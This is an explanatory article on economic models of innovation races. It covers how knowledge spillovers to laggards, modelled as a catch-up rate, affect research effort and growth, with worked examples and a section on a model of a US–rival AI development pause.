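# Catch-up rates in innovation races: how knowledge spillovers from leaders to laggards change research effort

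## Innovation races and knowledge spillovers

In an innovation race, rivals spend money on research to gain or keep a better technology than the others. The rivals are usually firms in one industry, but the same reasoning extends to countries. Research differs from other ways of competing, such as building a bigger factory, because it produces knowledge, which rivals can often pick up without paying. Economists model this spillover as a catch-up rate, h, which raises the laggard's chance of drawing level.

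The models grew out of economic growth theory. In its background paper for the 2025 Nobel Prize in economics, the Nobel committee credits Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt with a theory of growth through "creative destruction", in which new technology displaces old and some firms win at the expense of others. In their early model, a newcomer always replaced the leading firm, which left little room for a race between established rivals. Later work placed two lasting competitors in the same industry and tracked the gap between them.

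### Effort and the hazard rate

For example, two firms sell similar products. Each runs a laboratory, and a success lowers its production cost by a fixed proportion. A firm can choose how hard to try but not when it succeeds. In the models, trying harder means paying for a higher hazard rate, x, which is the chance per unit of time that the success happens now if it has not happened yet.

A firm with x = 0.5 per year has about a 0.14% chance of success on any given day. Its chance of succeeding within a year is 39%, and its average wait is 1/x, or two years. If the year passes without success, its chance for the following year is still 39%. Assuming that years of failed experiments bring the firm no closer to the answer is a strong simplification, but it makes the mathematics manageable because there is no need to track how long a project has been running.

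The cost of research effort rises faster than the hazard rate x. It is usually written as βx²/2, where β measures how expensive research is, so doubling x quadruples the cost. The marginal cost is βx, which is close to zero when x is small and rises with x. This is why both firms normally do some research at the same time. If cost rose only in proportion to x, the firm with less to gain might do none.

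### The value of a position

In these models, how much research effort is worthwhile for a firm depends on how much a success would change the value of its position, V. V is the present value of the firm's expected future profits, net of research costs, given where it stands in the race today.

Suppose a firm earns profit at rate π and discounts the future at interest rate r. Its own success, at hazard rate x, would move it to a position worth V⁺. Its rival's success, at hazard rate y, would move it to one worth V⁻. Over a very short time dt the firm collects π·dt, pays (βx²/2)·dt for research, and then holds V⁺ with probability x·dt, V⁻ with probability y·dt, and otherwise V as before. Setting V equal to the sum of these, discounting the future part by 1 − r·dt and dropping the negligible terms in dt² leaves

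rV = π − βx²/2 + x(V⁺ − V) − y(V − V⁻)

The interest that the firm's value, V, would earn in a bank equals the firm's profit, minus its research spending, plus the expected gain from its own success, minus the expected loss from its rival's success.

Only two terms contain the firm's own effort: the expected gain x(V⁺ − V) and the cost βx²/2. The firm does best where one more unit of x adds as much to the gain as to the cost, that is, where V⁺ − V = βx. This gives the effort rule:

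x = (value after success − value now) / β

Aghion, Harris and colleagues (2000), in *Competition, Imitation and Growth with Step-by-Step Innovation*, derive this rule for every position in their race. Encaoua and Ulph (2000), in *Catching-up or leapfrogging?*, use the version for a general cost function, in which the marginal cost of research equals the expected gain in value.

### A worked example

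This example illustrates the rule with invented numbers. Money is in millions of dollars, the interest rate is 5% a year and β is 60. For simplicity, no firm can get more than one step ahead, so the leader has nothing more to gain from research and does none.

| Position | Profit per year | Value | Gain from a success | Effort (x) | Average wait for a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead | 16.5 | 130 | none | 0 | – |
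| Level | 7.5 | 100 | 30 | 0.50 | 2 years |
| Behind | 0.67 | 80 | 20 | 0.33 | 3 years |

A level firm stands to gain 130 − 100 = 30, so it chooses x = 30/60 = 0.5. This costs 60 × 0.25/2 = 7.5 a year and brings an expected gain of 0.5 × 30 = 15 a year, a surplus of 7.5. At x = 0.4 or x = 0.6 the surplus would be 7.2, so 0.5 is the best choice. The values are also consistent. A level firm earns 7.5 a year and spends 7.5 on research. It expects to gain 15 from its own success and lose 0.5 × 20 = 10 from its rival's, which leaves 5, or 5% of its value of 100.

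Adding 50 to every value in the table changes no firm's effort, because effort depends only on the differences between values. The profits of a successful innovator are therefore a poor guide to research effort. A change that reduces winners' profits can still increase research if profits fall more for firms that have not yet won. Suppose a price war cut the value of being level from 100 to 90 and left the value of being ahead at 130. Effort when level would rise from 0.5 to 0.67. Economists call the extra effort a firm makes to get away from a close rival the escape-competition effect.

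### The gap, and strategies that depend on it

The competitor with the better technology is the leader and the one behind is the laggard. The number of steps between them is the gap, and when the gap is zero the two are neck-and-neck.

In these models, the technology gap between the firms is enough to describe the state of a race. In the model of Aghion, Harris and colleagues, each step forward divides a firm's unit cost by a fixed factor, set at 1.135 in one illustration, so a leader five steps ahead produces at about 53% of the laggard's cost. If both firms cut their costs by the same proportion, they cut their prices to match. Since customers in the model spend a fixed amount on each industry's goods, neither firm's profit changes. Profits therefore depend on the gap, not on the absolute level of technology.

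If profits depend only on the gap, it seems natural to let effort depend only on the gap too. Game theorists call this a Markov strategy. Maskin and Tirole (2001), in *Markov Perfect Equilibrium I. Observable Actions*, define it informally as a strategy that depends only on past events that still matter for payoffs. A Markov perfect equilibrium is a set of such strategies in which each player's strategy is the best reply to the others' from every position the game could reach, including those it never reaches. In a race, this equilibrium is a list of efforts, one for the leader and one for the laggard at each gap and one for neck-and-neck firms, such that no firm would want to change its own entry. The efforts in the table form such a list.

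Maskin and Tirole defend the restriction on practical and philosophical grounds. Dynamic games tend to have many equilibria, and the restriction rules out most of them. It also fits the idea that "bygones are bygones", meaning that players should act the same way in any two situations with the same prospects, however they got there.

Restricting firms to Markov strategies rules out some plausible behaviour. Two firms might keep a truce, each holding its research down as long as the other does and matching any increase. Such a truce requires each firm to react to its rival's past conduct, which a Markov strategy forbids unless that conduct has changed the gap between them. Maskin and Tirole also discuss an objection from the game theorist Ariel Rubinstein, who used bargaining as his example. If a player's strategy is to demand half of the surplus whatever has happened before, the other player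 must still expect a demand for half after seventeen rounds of demands for 60%, which is an odd belief. Maskin and Tirole answer that this story is about players who are unsure of each other's preferences, and that the equilibrium concept for that case lets beliefs change with experience. The answer seems fair, but it means that the standard race models describe firms that already know each other well.

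Aghion, Harris and colleagues find that an equilibrium that satisfies this restriction always exists in their race. With the quadratic cost βx²/2, it is also unique when steps are very small or very large.

### Drawing level or jumping ahead

Models must also assume what a laggard's success achieves, and their results depend heavily on that assumption. In the original Aghion–Howitt model, an outsider makes each innovation and takes over the whole market at once. *The Schumpeterian Growth Paradigm* (Aghion, Akcigit and Howitt, 2015) gives the value of such an innovation as the profit flow divided by the sum of the interest rate and the rate at which newcomers arrive, so the threat of replacement lowers the value just as a higher interest rate would. With a profit of 10 a year and an interest rate of 5%, a permanent monopoly would be worth 200. If a newcomer displaces the monopolist at a hazard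 rate of 0.15 per year, the value drops to 10/0.20, or 50.

In that setting, the incumbent does no research because it would gain less from innovating than an outsider would. A successful outsider goes from nothing to a monopoly, while the incumbent only replaces its monopoly with a somewhat better one. This is Kenneth Arrow's replacement effect. Because firms within the industry don't race each other, more competition or easier copying can only reduce the size or duration of the winner's reward, so research falls.

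Under what Encaoua and Ulph call strong leapfrogging, whoever innovates becomes the leader, and the old leader leaves the market. Under weak leapfrogging, the old leader stays in business as the new laggard. In a step-by-step race, a laggard has to catch up with the leader before it can overtake. Aghion, Akcigit and Howitt justify this requirement with tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that an innovator acquires along the way and that a rival cannot duplicate without doing its own research. The number of successes a laggard needs to catch up depends on the model, and in some models a single success closes a gap of any size.

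A model can allow both leapfrogging and step-by-step catch-up. In Encaoua and Ulph's model, a laggard who succeeds jumps past the leader with some probability and otherwise only catches up. Aghion, Harris and colleagues say their main results would hold, with minor changes, if a successful laggard took a small lead instead of drawing level. The step-by-step assumption matters because it creates neck-and-neck industries, where two firms push the frontier at once and each has a rival to escape.

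### What counts as a spillover

Jaffe's *The Importance of "Spillovers" in the Policy Mission* defines a knowledge spillover as one party using knowledge that another created and paying nothing for it, or less than it is worth. The obvious channel is reverse engineering, which means taking a product apart to learn how it works, but knowledge also spreads through patents, scientific publications, and employees who move to other firms. Rivals who see a firm drop a line of research can also save the cost of pursuing the same dead end. Jaffe points out that selling a new product usually reveals part of the knowledge behind it, so it is hard for a firm to profit from what it has learned without giving some of it away.

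Three other things look similar and need keeping apart.

Licensing also moves knowledge between firms, but the buyer pays. Arqué-Castells and Spulber (2022), in *Measuring the Private and Social Returns to R&D*, argue that the usual way of measuring spillovers ignores this market and so counts paid transfers as spillovers. They assembled data on technology deals between publicly held American firms and estimated the gains from this trade at about 10% of the firms' total revenue, according to the University of Groningen (2022). If they are right, some of the transfers that older estimates count as spillovers actually reward the innovator.

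When a computer maker improves its machines and competition stops it from raising the price to match, firms that buy the machines as inputs also gain from research they did not pay for. Griliches (1998), in *The Search for R&D Spillovers*, treats this largely as a problem of measuring prices properly, and reserves the term "true spillovers" for ideas that one research team borrows from another's results.

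An innovator can also harm rivals by taking their customers, which is known as business stealing and requires no transfer of knowledge. A firm's research can both help and hurt the same rival, so knowledge spillovers and business stealing are hard to tell apart in data. *Have R&D Spillovers Changed?* (Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen, 2018) separates them by measuring how close 1,985 American firms are to one another in technology, based on the technology classes of their patents, and in product markets, based on the industries in which they sell. Research by firms close in technology is associated with a higher market value for a firm, and research by firms close in product markets with a lower one.

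### Why the effect on effort is not obvious

Jaffe observes that a knowledge spillover to firms in other markets does not reduce the innovator's own profit. In a race, the knowledge goes to a direct competitor, so the spillover helps the laggard and reduces the leader's return.

The table assumes no knowledge spillovers. Two level firms succeed at a combined rate of one innovation a year, so the industry stays level for an average of one year before one firm pulls ahead. The laggard then takes an average of three years to catch up. The industry is therefore level only a quarter of the time, but half of all research effort occurs during that time, because combined effort is 1.0 when the firms are level and 0.33 when they are apart.

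When some of the leader's knowledge reaches the laggard, a lead lasts for less time, so it is worth less. If its value fell from 130 to 124 and nothing else changed, effort when the firms are level would drop from 0.5 to 0.4. The laggard may also do less research, because being behind is less bad when spillovers help it catch up. These are incentive effects, changes in effort at a given gap, and here they all reduce research. But spillovers also shorten the three years that the industry spends apart, so the firms are level more often, which is when they try hardest. This is the composition effect, a change in how often industries are neck-and-neck or far apart. A higher catch-up rate can therefore reduce research spending at every gap and still increase average spending. Which effect is larger depends on the size of h and on how effort varies with the gap.

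## Ways of writing a catch-up rate into a race

Depending on the model, a catch-up rate of 0.1 a year might mean that a laggard draws level after ten years on average, that it gains one step in that time, or that about a tenth of the gap closes each year. A value of h from one model therefore can't be used unchanged in another, and each way of writing it rests on different assumptions about how knowledge spills over.

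### A constant added to the laggard's hazard rate

The simplest method gives the laggard a bonus. If its own research buys a hazard rate of x, it catches up at the rate

x + h

where h is a constant. This is the form that Aghion and colleagues use. They call h the ease of imitation and treat it as a stand-in for weak legal barriers, especially weak patent law, against using a rival's discoveries. Leaders and neck-and-neck firms get no bonus and advance at x alone.

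Independent hazard rates add up, so the laggard catches up at a combined rate of x + h, and the h part costs it nothing. The laggard in the earlier example had x = 0.33 and waited three years on average. With h = 0.1 and the same effort, its combined rate would be 0.43 and its average wait 2.3 years, and about 23% of its catch-ups would come from the leader's knowledge. If it stopped its own research, it would still catch up after ten years on average.

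Taken alone, h works the same way as x. The average wait for a catch-up is 1/h years, and the chance of at least one within a year is 1 − e^(−h).

| h per year | Average wait | Chance within one year | Chance within five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 50 years | 2% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 10 years | 10% | 39% |
| 0.5 | 2 years | 39% | 92% |
| 1 | 1 year | 63% | 99% |
| 2 | 6 months | 86% | almost certain |

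At low values the rate and the yearly probability are nearly equal, so they are easy to confuse. Chen and Ming (2022), in *R&D Heterogeneity and Countercyclical Productivity Dispersion*, write the laggard's hazard rate as λa + h, where a is research effort and λ its efficiency, so λa is the x used here. They then describe h as the probability that the laggard moves a step ahead. This makes little difference when h is 0.1, but the description cannot hold for rates above 1.

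A constant h also makes a discovery the leader made yesterday as likely to leak as one it made fifteen years ago, which is a poor description of a patent. In *Intellectual Property Rights Policy, Competition and Innovation*, Acemoglu and Akcigit (2012) let patents expire at random because a fixed patent length makes the equations for a firm's value intractable. Replacing a twenty-year patent with a hazard rate of 0.05 keeps the average life at twenty years, but gives the patent a 22% chance of expiring within five years and a 14% chance of lasting more than forty.

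The patent expiry rates that modellers choose do not match legal patent terms. *Do Low Interest Rates Harm Innovation, Competition, and Productivity Growth?* (López-Salido, Goldberg and Chikis, 2021) compares the rates in several earlier models. The rate is 0.039 a year in a model by Liu, Mian and Sufi, 0.02 in a version of Acemoglu and Akcigit's, and 0.0109 in one by Akcigit and Ates. These rates imply average waits of 26, 50 and 92 years, all longer than a legal patent term.

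The leader also cannot affect a constant h. In practice, it might keep a new technology off the market so that rivals cannot reverse-engineer it. Aghion and colleagues tried a version in which a laggard catches up only to the best technology that the leader has put to use. They found that leaders sometimes shelve an innovation, but never one that puts them just one step ahead. Allowing leaders to do this did not change their conclusions.

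The most doubtful assumption is probably that the laggard can learn without doing any research. Other models instead make a firm's ability to learn depend on its own research.

### One step or the whole gap

The expression x + h gives the timing of a catch-up but not how far the laggard moves. In the model of Aghion and colleagues, one event closes the whole gap, whatever its size. Acemoglu and Akcigit call this quick catch-up. They also study slow catch-up, in which each success moves the laggard up one step.

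The difference between quick and slow catch-up grows with the gap. Suppose both firms stop their own research when the laggard is five steps behind, and h is 0.1 a year. The laggard draws level after ten years on average with quick catch-up, and after fifty with slow catch-up. If the leader keeps working, the laggard may never draw level under slow catch-up. A leader that advances at 0.3 steps a year pulls away, on average, from a laggard that advances at 0.2. Under quick catch-up, the same laggard would draw level about every five years, however hard the leader worked.

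Step size also matters under slow catch-up, because values of h can't be meaningfully compared across such models without it. López-Salido and colleagues estimate that one step raises productivity by 1.8%, while the illustration in Aghion and colleagues uses 13.5%. With h = 0.1, the leader's knowledge would add about 0.2% a year to the laggard's productivity with the smaller step and about 1.3% with the larger.

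Chen and Ming use slow catch-up and limit how large the gap can get, because they reason that firms too far apart stop competing, as makers of carriages and cars did. If the gap is at its maximum and the leader innovates, the laggard automatically moves up a step. They justify this by supposing that the leader's oldest patents lapse, or that a slightly better newcomer replaces the laggard. The automatic step is a second spillover in addition to h. At the maximum gap, the laggard advances at a rate of λa + h plus the leader's hazard rate, so the more research the leader does, the faster the laggard advances. This second spillover matters little if industries seldom reach the maximum gap. When the maximum gap is one step, quick and slow catch-up are the same.

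López-Salido and colleagues combine the two. A laggard's success closes the whole gap with probability φ and otherwise moves it one step. Patent expiry, at a rate that they write as η and that corresponds to h, has its own probability ζ of closing the gap. So a laggard two or more steps behind

- draws level at the rate φx + ζh
- moves up one step at the rate (1 − φ)x + (1 − ζ)h.

When a laggard is s steps behind, a success in research moves it forward 1 + φ(s − 1) steps on average. φ is estimated at 0.283 from data on American firms, so a laggard ten steps behind gains about 3.5 steps per success. If the leader stands still, the average number of successes the laggard needs to draw level approaches 1/φ as the gap grows. That limit is about 3.5 at the estimated φ, and 20 even if φ is only 0.05.

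Their main estimate sets the rate of patent expiry, and therefore h, to zero, but one success can still close a lead that took the laggard's rival ten successes to build. Some of that jump could be a knowledge spillover, because it is easier to reach a level of technology that someone has already shown to be possible. The jump could also be the laggard's own radical invention, as López-Salido and colleagues describe it. The mathematics is the same in both cases, so a model with h = 0 may still include a large spillover in its assumption about how far one success moves the laggard.

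### A rate that falls with distance

Aghion and colleagues had doubts about a constant h. They thought it might be more realistic for imitation to become harder, and research more expensive, the further behind a firm is. To test this they let a laggard n steps behind catch up at the rate

(x + h)e^(−ξn)

where ξ measures how quickly distance hurts. One success still closes the whole gap, but successes become rarer.

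With ξ = 0.1 and x + h = 0.43, as before, a laggard one step behind waits 2.6 years on average to catch up, and one ten steps behind waits 6.3. Under one-step catch-up, the second laggard would need ten successes and about 23 years, so this form lets laggards close moderate gaps much faster. But its expected wait grows exponentially with the gap, while the wait under one-step catch-up grows linearly, so beyond about 36 steps one-step catch-up would be faster. Aghion and colleagues report that the two versions give qualitatively similar results.

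Under this formula, the ground a laggard gains per year is, on average, the gap times the catch-up rate, or n(x + h)e^(−ξn). This rises with the gap at first, because each success closes a larger gap, and peaks at n = 1/ξ. It then falls, because a firm that is very far behind can use little of what it sees. With ξ = 0.1, a laggard recovers 0.4 steps a year from one step behind, 1.6 from ten behind and 0.6 from thirty behind.

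The drawback of this simplicity is that ξ shrinks both h, the help from the leader, and x, the return on the laggard's own research, by the same proportion. In some cases the proportions should plausibly differ. A laggard far behind may be unable to understand the frontier technology but still able to improve its own outdated process easily. Separate decay rates for x and h would allow for that, but would add another parameter to estimate.

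### A rate set by patent rules

Distance can also matter because the law makes it matter. Acemoglu and Akcigit let the expiry rate depend on the gap. They write it as η with a subscript n, which becomes h with a subscript here, so a laggard n steps behind draws level at the rate

x₋ₙ + hₙ

where x₋ₙ is its own effort. Over a short time dt, the gap grows by one step with probability xₙ·dt, where xₙ is the leader's effort, and falls to zero with probability (x₋ₙ + hₙ)·dt. Otherwise it stays as it is. If hₙ is zero the leader has full protection at that gap, and as hₙ grows without limit protection disappears the moment the leader gets there.

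The catch-up rate is now a list of numbers, h₁, h₂, h₃ and so on, one for each size of lead, and a government chooses them. It could set h₁ = 0.2 and h₅ = 0.02, giving a small lead five years of protection on average and a large one fifty. Or it could set higher rates for larger leads by forcing dominant firms to share their knowledge. Acemoglu and Akcigit cite the European Commission's order, reported in 2004, that Microsoft share secret information about its operating system with other software companies. They find that larger leads should get more protection, a result that depends on how firms with small leads respond.

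This is only a loose description of patent law. In the main version of the model, the laggard catches up completely and at once when the leader's patent protection expires. Real patents lapse one at a time, oldest first, which is closer to slow catch-up. The rule also requires an official who can observe the gap, and a firm that expected to lose protection once its lead reached a certain size would have reason to hide how far ahead it was.

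Patent law is also not the only influence on how fast laggards catch up. If hₙ is the whole catch-up rate, a government can set it to zero. But departing employees can take knowledge to other firms before a patent expires, so a more realistic list of rates would have a minimum above zero that patent policy cannot change.

### Diffusion in proportion to the gap

All the forms so far make catching up a matter of chance. An older approach makes it a steady flow. Nelson and Phelps (1966), in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*, started from the observation that better-educated American farmers took up productive new methods earlier than others. They distinguished the best technology available, T, from the technology in use, A, and proposed that practice improves at a rate proportional to the difference:

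dA/dt = h(T − A)

They use h for education and Φ(h) for the rate called h here. Education matters in their theory because it raises that rate.

Suppose the frontier T grows by 2% a year and h is 0.1. If practice is far behind, it improves faster than the frontier and the gap narrows. Its improvement then slows until it also grows at 2% a year. At that point the frontier stays 20% ahead of practice (the growth rate divided by h, or 0.02/0.1), a lag of about nine years. Doubling h would cut the gap to 10% without changing long-run growth. The gap would disappear only if the frontier stopped growing.

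Diffusion narrows the gap at the same rate that quick catch-up does on average, if both have the same h. Suppose a thousand industries each have a gap of 50 points and no research under way, and the laggard in each closes the whole gap at a hazard rate of 0.1 a year. At first, the average gap falls by 0.1 × 50 = 5 points a year, exactly as it would under diffusion at h = 0.1. The two forms can therefore be hard to tell apart for the economy as a whole. Within a single industry they look very different, because quick catch-up leaves the gap unchanged until the day it vanishes, while diffusion shrinks it continuously. Under diffusion, 1 − e^(−h) is the share of the gap that disappears in a year, whereas under quick catch-up it is the probability that the laggard catches up within a year.

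### When the leader pauses

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, adds the laggard's own research to this idea and applies it to two countries developing AI. Capability in the model is an index that runs from 0, where AI automates machine learning engineering, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every field. The laggard advances at the speed a + hG, where a is the speed of its own research and G is the gap in capability. Gan's symbol for h is δ. If the leader advances at speed ν, the gap changes at the rate

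ν − a − hG

The leader adds ν, and the laggard's research and diffusion take away the rest. The gap stops changing when these balance, at

G* = (ν − a)/h

If the leader advances at least as fast as the laggard would through its own research alone, the laggard never overtakes it, because diffusion falls to zero as the gap closes. A slower leader eventually loses its lead if both programmes continue.

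Now let the leader halt, so that ν = 0. The gap shrinks at a + hG, and solving this equation from a starting gap G₀ gives

G(t) = (G₀ + a/h)e^(−ht) − a/h

This reaches zero when e^(ht) = 1 + hG₀/a, so the time to catch up is

T* = (1/h) ln(1 + hG₀/a)

This time is longer than the raw lead, which is how many months ago the leader was where the laggard is today. If the laggard has been keeping pace, its speed is a + hG₀ and the raw lead is G₀/(a + hG₀). Once the leader stops, the laggard slows down because each advance leaves it less to copy, and it covers the last stretch almost entirely by its own research.

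With constant speeds, a raw lead of six months and a catch-up time of twelve require h of about 0.13 a month. Setting the starting gap to 100 points gives this path:

| Months since the halt | Gap | Speed from own research | Speed from diffusion | Total speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 3.4 | 13.3 | 16.7 |
| 4 | 48 | 3.4 | 6.4 | 9.8 |
| 8 | 18 | 3.4 | 2.4 | 5.8 |
| 12 | 0 | 3.4 | 0 | 3.4 |

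At its original speed, the laggard would have closed the gap in month six. By then it has closed more than two thirds of the gap, and it needs six more months to close the rest.

If the leader only halves its speed, to 8.3 points a month, the gap settles towards 37 points and the laggard never overtakes. But with this smaller lead, the leader could stop for only 6.8 months before the laggard drew level.

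### Where the numbers in Gan's model come from

Gan took the two main inputs, a six-month lag and a twelve-month catch-up time, from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of "tentative proposals" for American regulation by the AI Futures Project, which publishes AI forecasts. The full model also lets research accelerate as AI improves and computing power grows. Fitted to those inputs, the model gives an h of 10.6% of the gap per month and implies that 81% of the laggard's initial progress comes from diffusion.

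The 81% is calculated from assumed inputs, not measured, as Gan acknowledges, and it depends heavily on those assumptions. With constant speeds and a twelve-month catch-up, the diffusion share would be 58% for a raw lead of eight months and 94% for a raw lead of four months. If the assumed catch-up time equalled the raw lead, the share would be zero. The calculation shows what follows from assuming a six-month lead and a twelve-month catch-up, but it is not evidence that AI knowledge leaks this fast.

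In Gan's model, a laggard that relies less on diffusion catches a halted leader sooner, given the same lag and initial speed. Gan held the lag at six months and reduced the laggard's reliance on diffusion, raising the laggard's own research to keep its initial speed the same. The laggard took 12 months to catch up when 81% of its progress came from diffusion, 7.6 months at 41%, and 6 months with no diffusion.

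Halving the diffusion parameter h lengthens the catch-up time only from 12 months to 14.9 months, because the slow last stretch depends mostly on the laggard's own research.

The formula for T* also treats a as fixed, which is doubtful for AI. In Gan's scenario, computing power doubles every six months even while both countries pause. The gap in capability stays the same, but the later a laggard secretly resumed work, the more computing power it would have. It would need 12 months to catch up if it broke the agreement at the start, 8.6 months if it did so after one year, and 5.7 months after two.

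Proportional diffusion has further weaknesses that better inputs would not fix. The size of "a tenth of the gap" depends on the scale, and an index of AI capability has no natural unit. Stretching the upper half of the index would change how fast the same leak appeared to close the gap. The rule also implies that a competitor learns faster in absolute terms the further behind it is, without limit, whereas under the e^(−ξn) form it learns least once it is far enough behind. In Gan's simulations, the laggard's research follows a set path, so a higher h speeds up its progress without giving it a reason to do less research of its own.

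## A race with a lead of at most one step

In Gan's simulations, the laggard does the same amount of research however much leaks to it. To see how a firm would respond to leaks, Aghion and colleagues start with the kind of race in the first section's example, where no firm can get more than one step ahead and the leader does no research. They then need to work out only the research efforts of a neck-and-neck firm, x₀, and a laggard, x₋₁.

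### The effort of level firms

Let π₁, π₀ and π₋₁ be the yearly profits of a leader, a neck-and-neck firm and a laggard, and V₁, V₀ and V₋₁ the values of their positions. The general value equation from the first section then takes three forms:

- Leader: rV₁ = π₁ − (x₋₁ + h)(V₁ − V₀)
- Neck-and-neck firm: rV₀ = π₀ − βx₀²/2 + x₀(V₁ − V₀) − x₀(V₀ − V₋₁)
- Laggard: rV₋₁ = π₋₁ − βx₋₁²/2 + (x₋₁ + h)(V₀ − V₋₁)

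The catch-up rate does not appear in the middle equation because level firms have nothing to copy from each other. The last x₀ in that equation is the rival's effort, which the firm takes as given. In equilibrium, it equals the firm's own effort.

By the effort rule, V₁ − V₀ = βx₀ and V₀ − V₋₁ = βx₋₁. Write Γ₀ for π₁ − π₀, the extra profit from taking the lead. Subtracting the neck-and-neck equation from the leader's and replacing the differences in value with efforts leaves

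rβx₀ = Γ₀ − hβx₀ − βx₀²/2

The left side is the yearly interest on the value of a lead. It equals the extra profit, minus the expected loss when the leader's knowledge leaks, minus βx₀²/2, which is the surplus that a level firm earns from its own research and gives up once it is ahead. Dividing by β and rearranging gives

x₀²/2 + (r + h)x₀ = Γ₀/β

The laggard's effort drops out of this equation because two effects cancel. A harder-working laggard ends a lead sooner, which lowers the value of leading. But a laggard works hard only when being behind is bad, and a level firm risks falling behind, so the value of being level is lower too. With quadratic costs, the two reductions are exactly equal.

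The interest rate and the catch-up rate appear only as the sum r + h. A firm that faces 3% interest and a catch-up rate of 0.05 therefore tries exactly as hard as one that faces 8% interest and no leaks. Both rates shrink the value of a lead, one because the profits come later and the other because they may stop. The solution is

x₀ = √((r + h)² + 2Γ₀/β) − (r + h)

which falls as h rises.

### The effort of the laggard

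Write Γ₋₁ for π₀ − π₋₁, the extra profit from catching up. Subtracting the laggard's equation from the neck-and-neck one gives

x₋₁²/2 + (r + h + x₀)x₋₁ = Γ₋₁/β + x₀²/2

The laggard discounts the gain from catching up at r + h + x₀, which includes h because it might have caught up without its own research, and x₀ because its rival may soon pull ahead again. The term x₀²/2 on the right is the surplus from doing research while level. It gives the laggard a reason to do research even if drawing level brings no extra profit, since a firm must be level before it can lead.

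A laggard always does less research than a level firm. Aghion and colleagues show that, as long as there is some competition, two level firms earn less in total than a leader and a laggard, so Γ₀ is larger than Γ₋₁. If x₋₁ were equal to x₀, the left side of the laggard's equation would be Γ₀/β + x₀², which is more than the right side, so x₋₁ must be lower than x₀.

When h rises, the laggard's effort falls for two reasons. It loses less by waiting, and drawing level is worth less because level firms now race for a smaller prize. But its effort always falls by less than h rises, so the total catch-up rate x₋₁ + h increases. *Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005) proves this for an interest rate of zero, and it also holds at positive interest rates.

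In the first section's example, setting h to 0.1 would raise the laggard's total rate from 0.33 to 0.43 if its effort stayed the same. Once both firms adjust, the effort of level firms falls from 0.50 to 0.42 and the laggard's falls from 0.33 to 0.28. The laggard's total rate is then 0.38, so its lower effort offsets about half of the help.

### How often firms are level, and how fast technology grows

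Suppose that an economy has many such industries, and let μ₀ be the share that are neck-and-neck. Either firm can break a tie, so industries leave the level state at the rate 2x₀. They return at the rate x₋₁ + h. The share settles where the two flows match:

μ₀ · 2x₀ = (1 − μ₀)(x₋₁ + h), so μ₀ = (x₋₁ + h)/(2x₀ + x₋₁ + h)

Only a success by a level firm produces a technology that nobody had before, since a laggard's success reproduces what the leader already has. Between one tie and the next, the costs of both firms fall by the factor γ and the industry's output rises by the same factor, which adds ln γ to the logarithm of output. The growth rate is therefore

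g = μ₀ · 2x₀ · ln γ = 2x₀(x₋₁ + h) ln γ / (2x₀ + x₋₁ + h)

Turning the formula upside down makes it easier to read:

ln γ / g = 1/(2x₀) + 1/(x₋₁ + h)

In each round, an industry's firms are level for 1/(2x₀) years on average, and then one firm leads for 1/(x₋₁ + h) years on average. Each round yields one new technology, so growth is faster when rounds are shorter. A higher h lengthens the level period, because level firms do less research, and shortens the period when one firm leads.

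### A worked example

Suppose a leader earns 3 million a year, a neck-and-neck firm 1 million and a laggard nothing. With β = 100 million, Γ₀/β is 0.02 and Γ₋₁/β is 0.01. The interest rate is 3%. Without leaks, x₀ = √(0.0009 + 0.04) − 0.03 = 0.172, and the laggard's equation then gives x₋₁ = 0.099. The table shows the same calculation for three higher catch-up rates. The last column, g/ln γ, is the number of new technologies per industry per year.

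| h | Level effort (x₀) | Laggard effort (x₋₁) | Total catch-up (x₋₁ + h) | Share level | Years level per round | Years apart per round | g/ln γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.172 | 0.099 | 0.099 | 22% | 2.9 | 10.1 | 0.077 |
| 0.05 | 0.135 | 0.076 | 0.126 | 32% | 3.7 | 8.0 | 0.086 |
| 0.15 | 0.089 | 0.048 | 0.198 | 53% | 5.6 | 5.1 | 0.094 |
| 0.5 | 0.036 | 0.019 | 0.519 | 88% | 13.7 | 1.9 | 0.064 |

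If each step divides costs by 1.3, growth is 2.0% a year without leaks, 2.3% at h = 0.05, 2.5% at h = 0.15 and 1.7% at h = 0.5. Growth peaks near h = 0.15 and falls back to 2.0% at about h = 0.36, a pattern economists call an inverted U.

In the example, growth follows an inverted U as the catch-up rate h rises, but research spending falls. The two firms together spend an average of 1.04 million a year on research when h is zero, 0.47 million when it is 0.15 and 0.12 million when it is 0.5. At the growth-maximising catch-up rate, the industry advances 22% faster than with no catch-up on less than half the spending, so lower research budgets do not mean that the spillover slowed growth. Part of the saving comes from less duplicated work, since the laggard now gets for free some of the knowledge it used to pay for. The rest arises because each success costs more when firms put in more effort.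 A level firm pays βx₀/2 per expected success, which is 8.6 million at the higher pace and 4.5 million at the lower one.

### Incentive effect against composition effect

The table combines two effects. If h rises while both efforts stay at their values without leaks, firms are level more of the time, and the resulting change is the composition effect. The further change when firms adjust their efforts is the incentive effect.

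| h | Composition effect on g/ln γ | Incentive effect on g/ln γ | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | +0.027 | −0.018 | +0.009 |
| 0.15 | +0.068 | −0.051 | +0.017 |
| 0.5 | +0.142 | −0.155 | −0.013 |

The split is imperfect because effort also affects how often firms are level. When h is 0.15, level firms try half as hard as they would without leaks, so ties last longer. Industries are level 53% of the time, compared with 42% if effort had not changed. A tie that lasts because neither firm is trying hard does not add to growth, so the extra time counts here as part of the incentive effect.

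Aghion and colleagues prove that growth in this model always rises when h first moves above zero, whatever the interest rate, the cost of research or the exact profits. This is because the same change in a hazard rate changes the average wait much more when the wait is long, and the wait is longer when the firms are apart. Only the laggard is then doing research to reach the next round, and it tries less hard than each of the two firms does when they are level. Without leaks, an industry therefore always spends more than twice as long apart as level. Raising a hazard rate from 0.10 to 0.11 shortens the average wait by eleven months, while lowering one from 0.34 to 0.33 lengthens it by about one month.

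In the example, an h of 0.01 adds 0.15 years to the part of the round when the firms are level and cuts 0.47 years from the part when one is ahead. The first leaks therefore save about three times as much time as they add.

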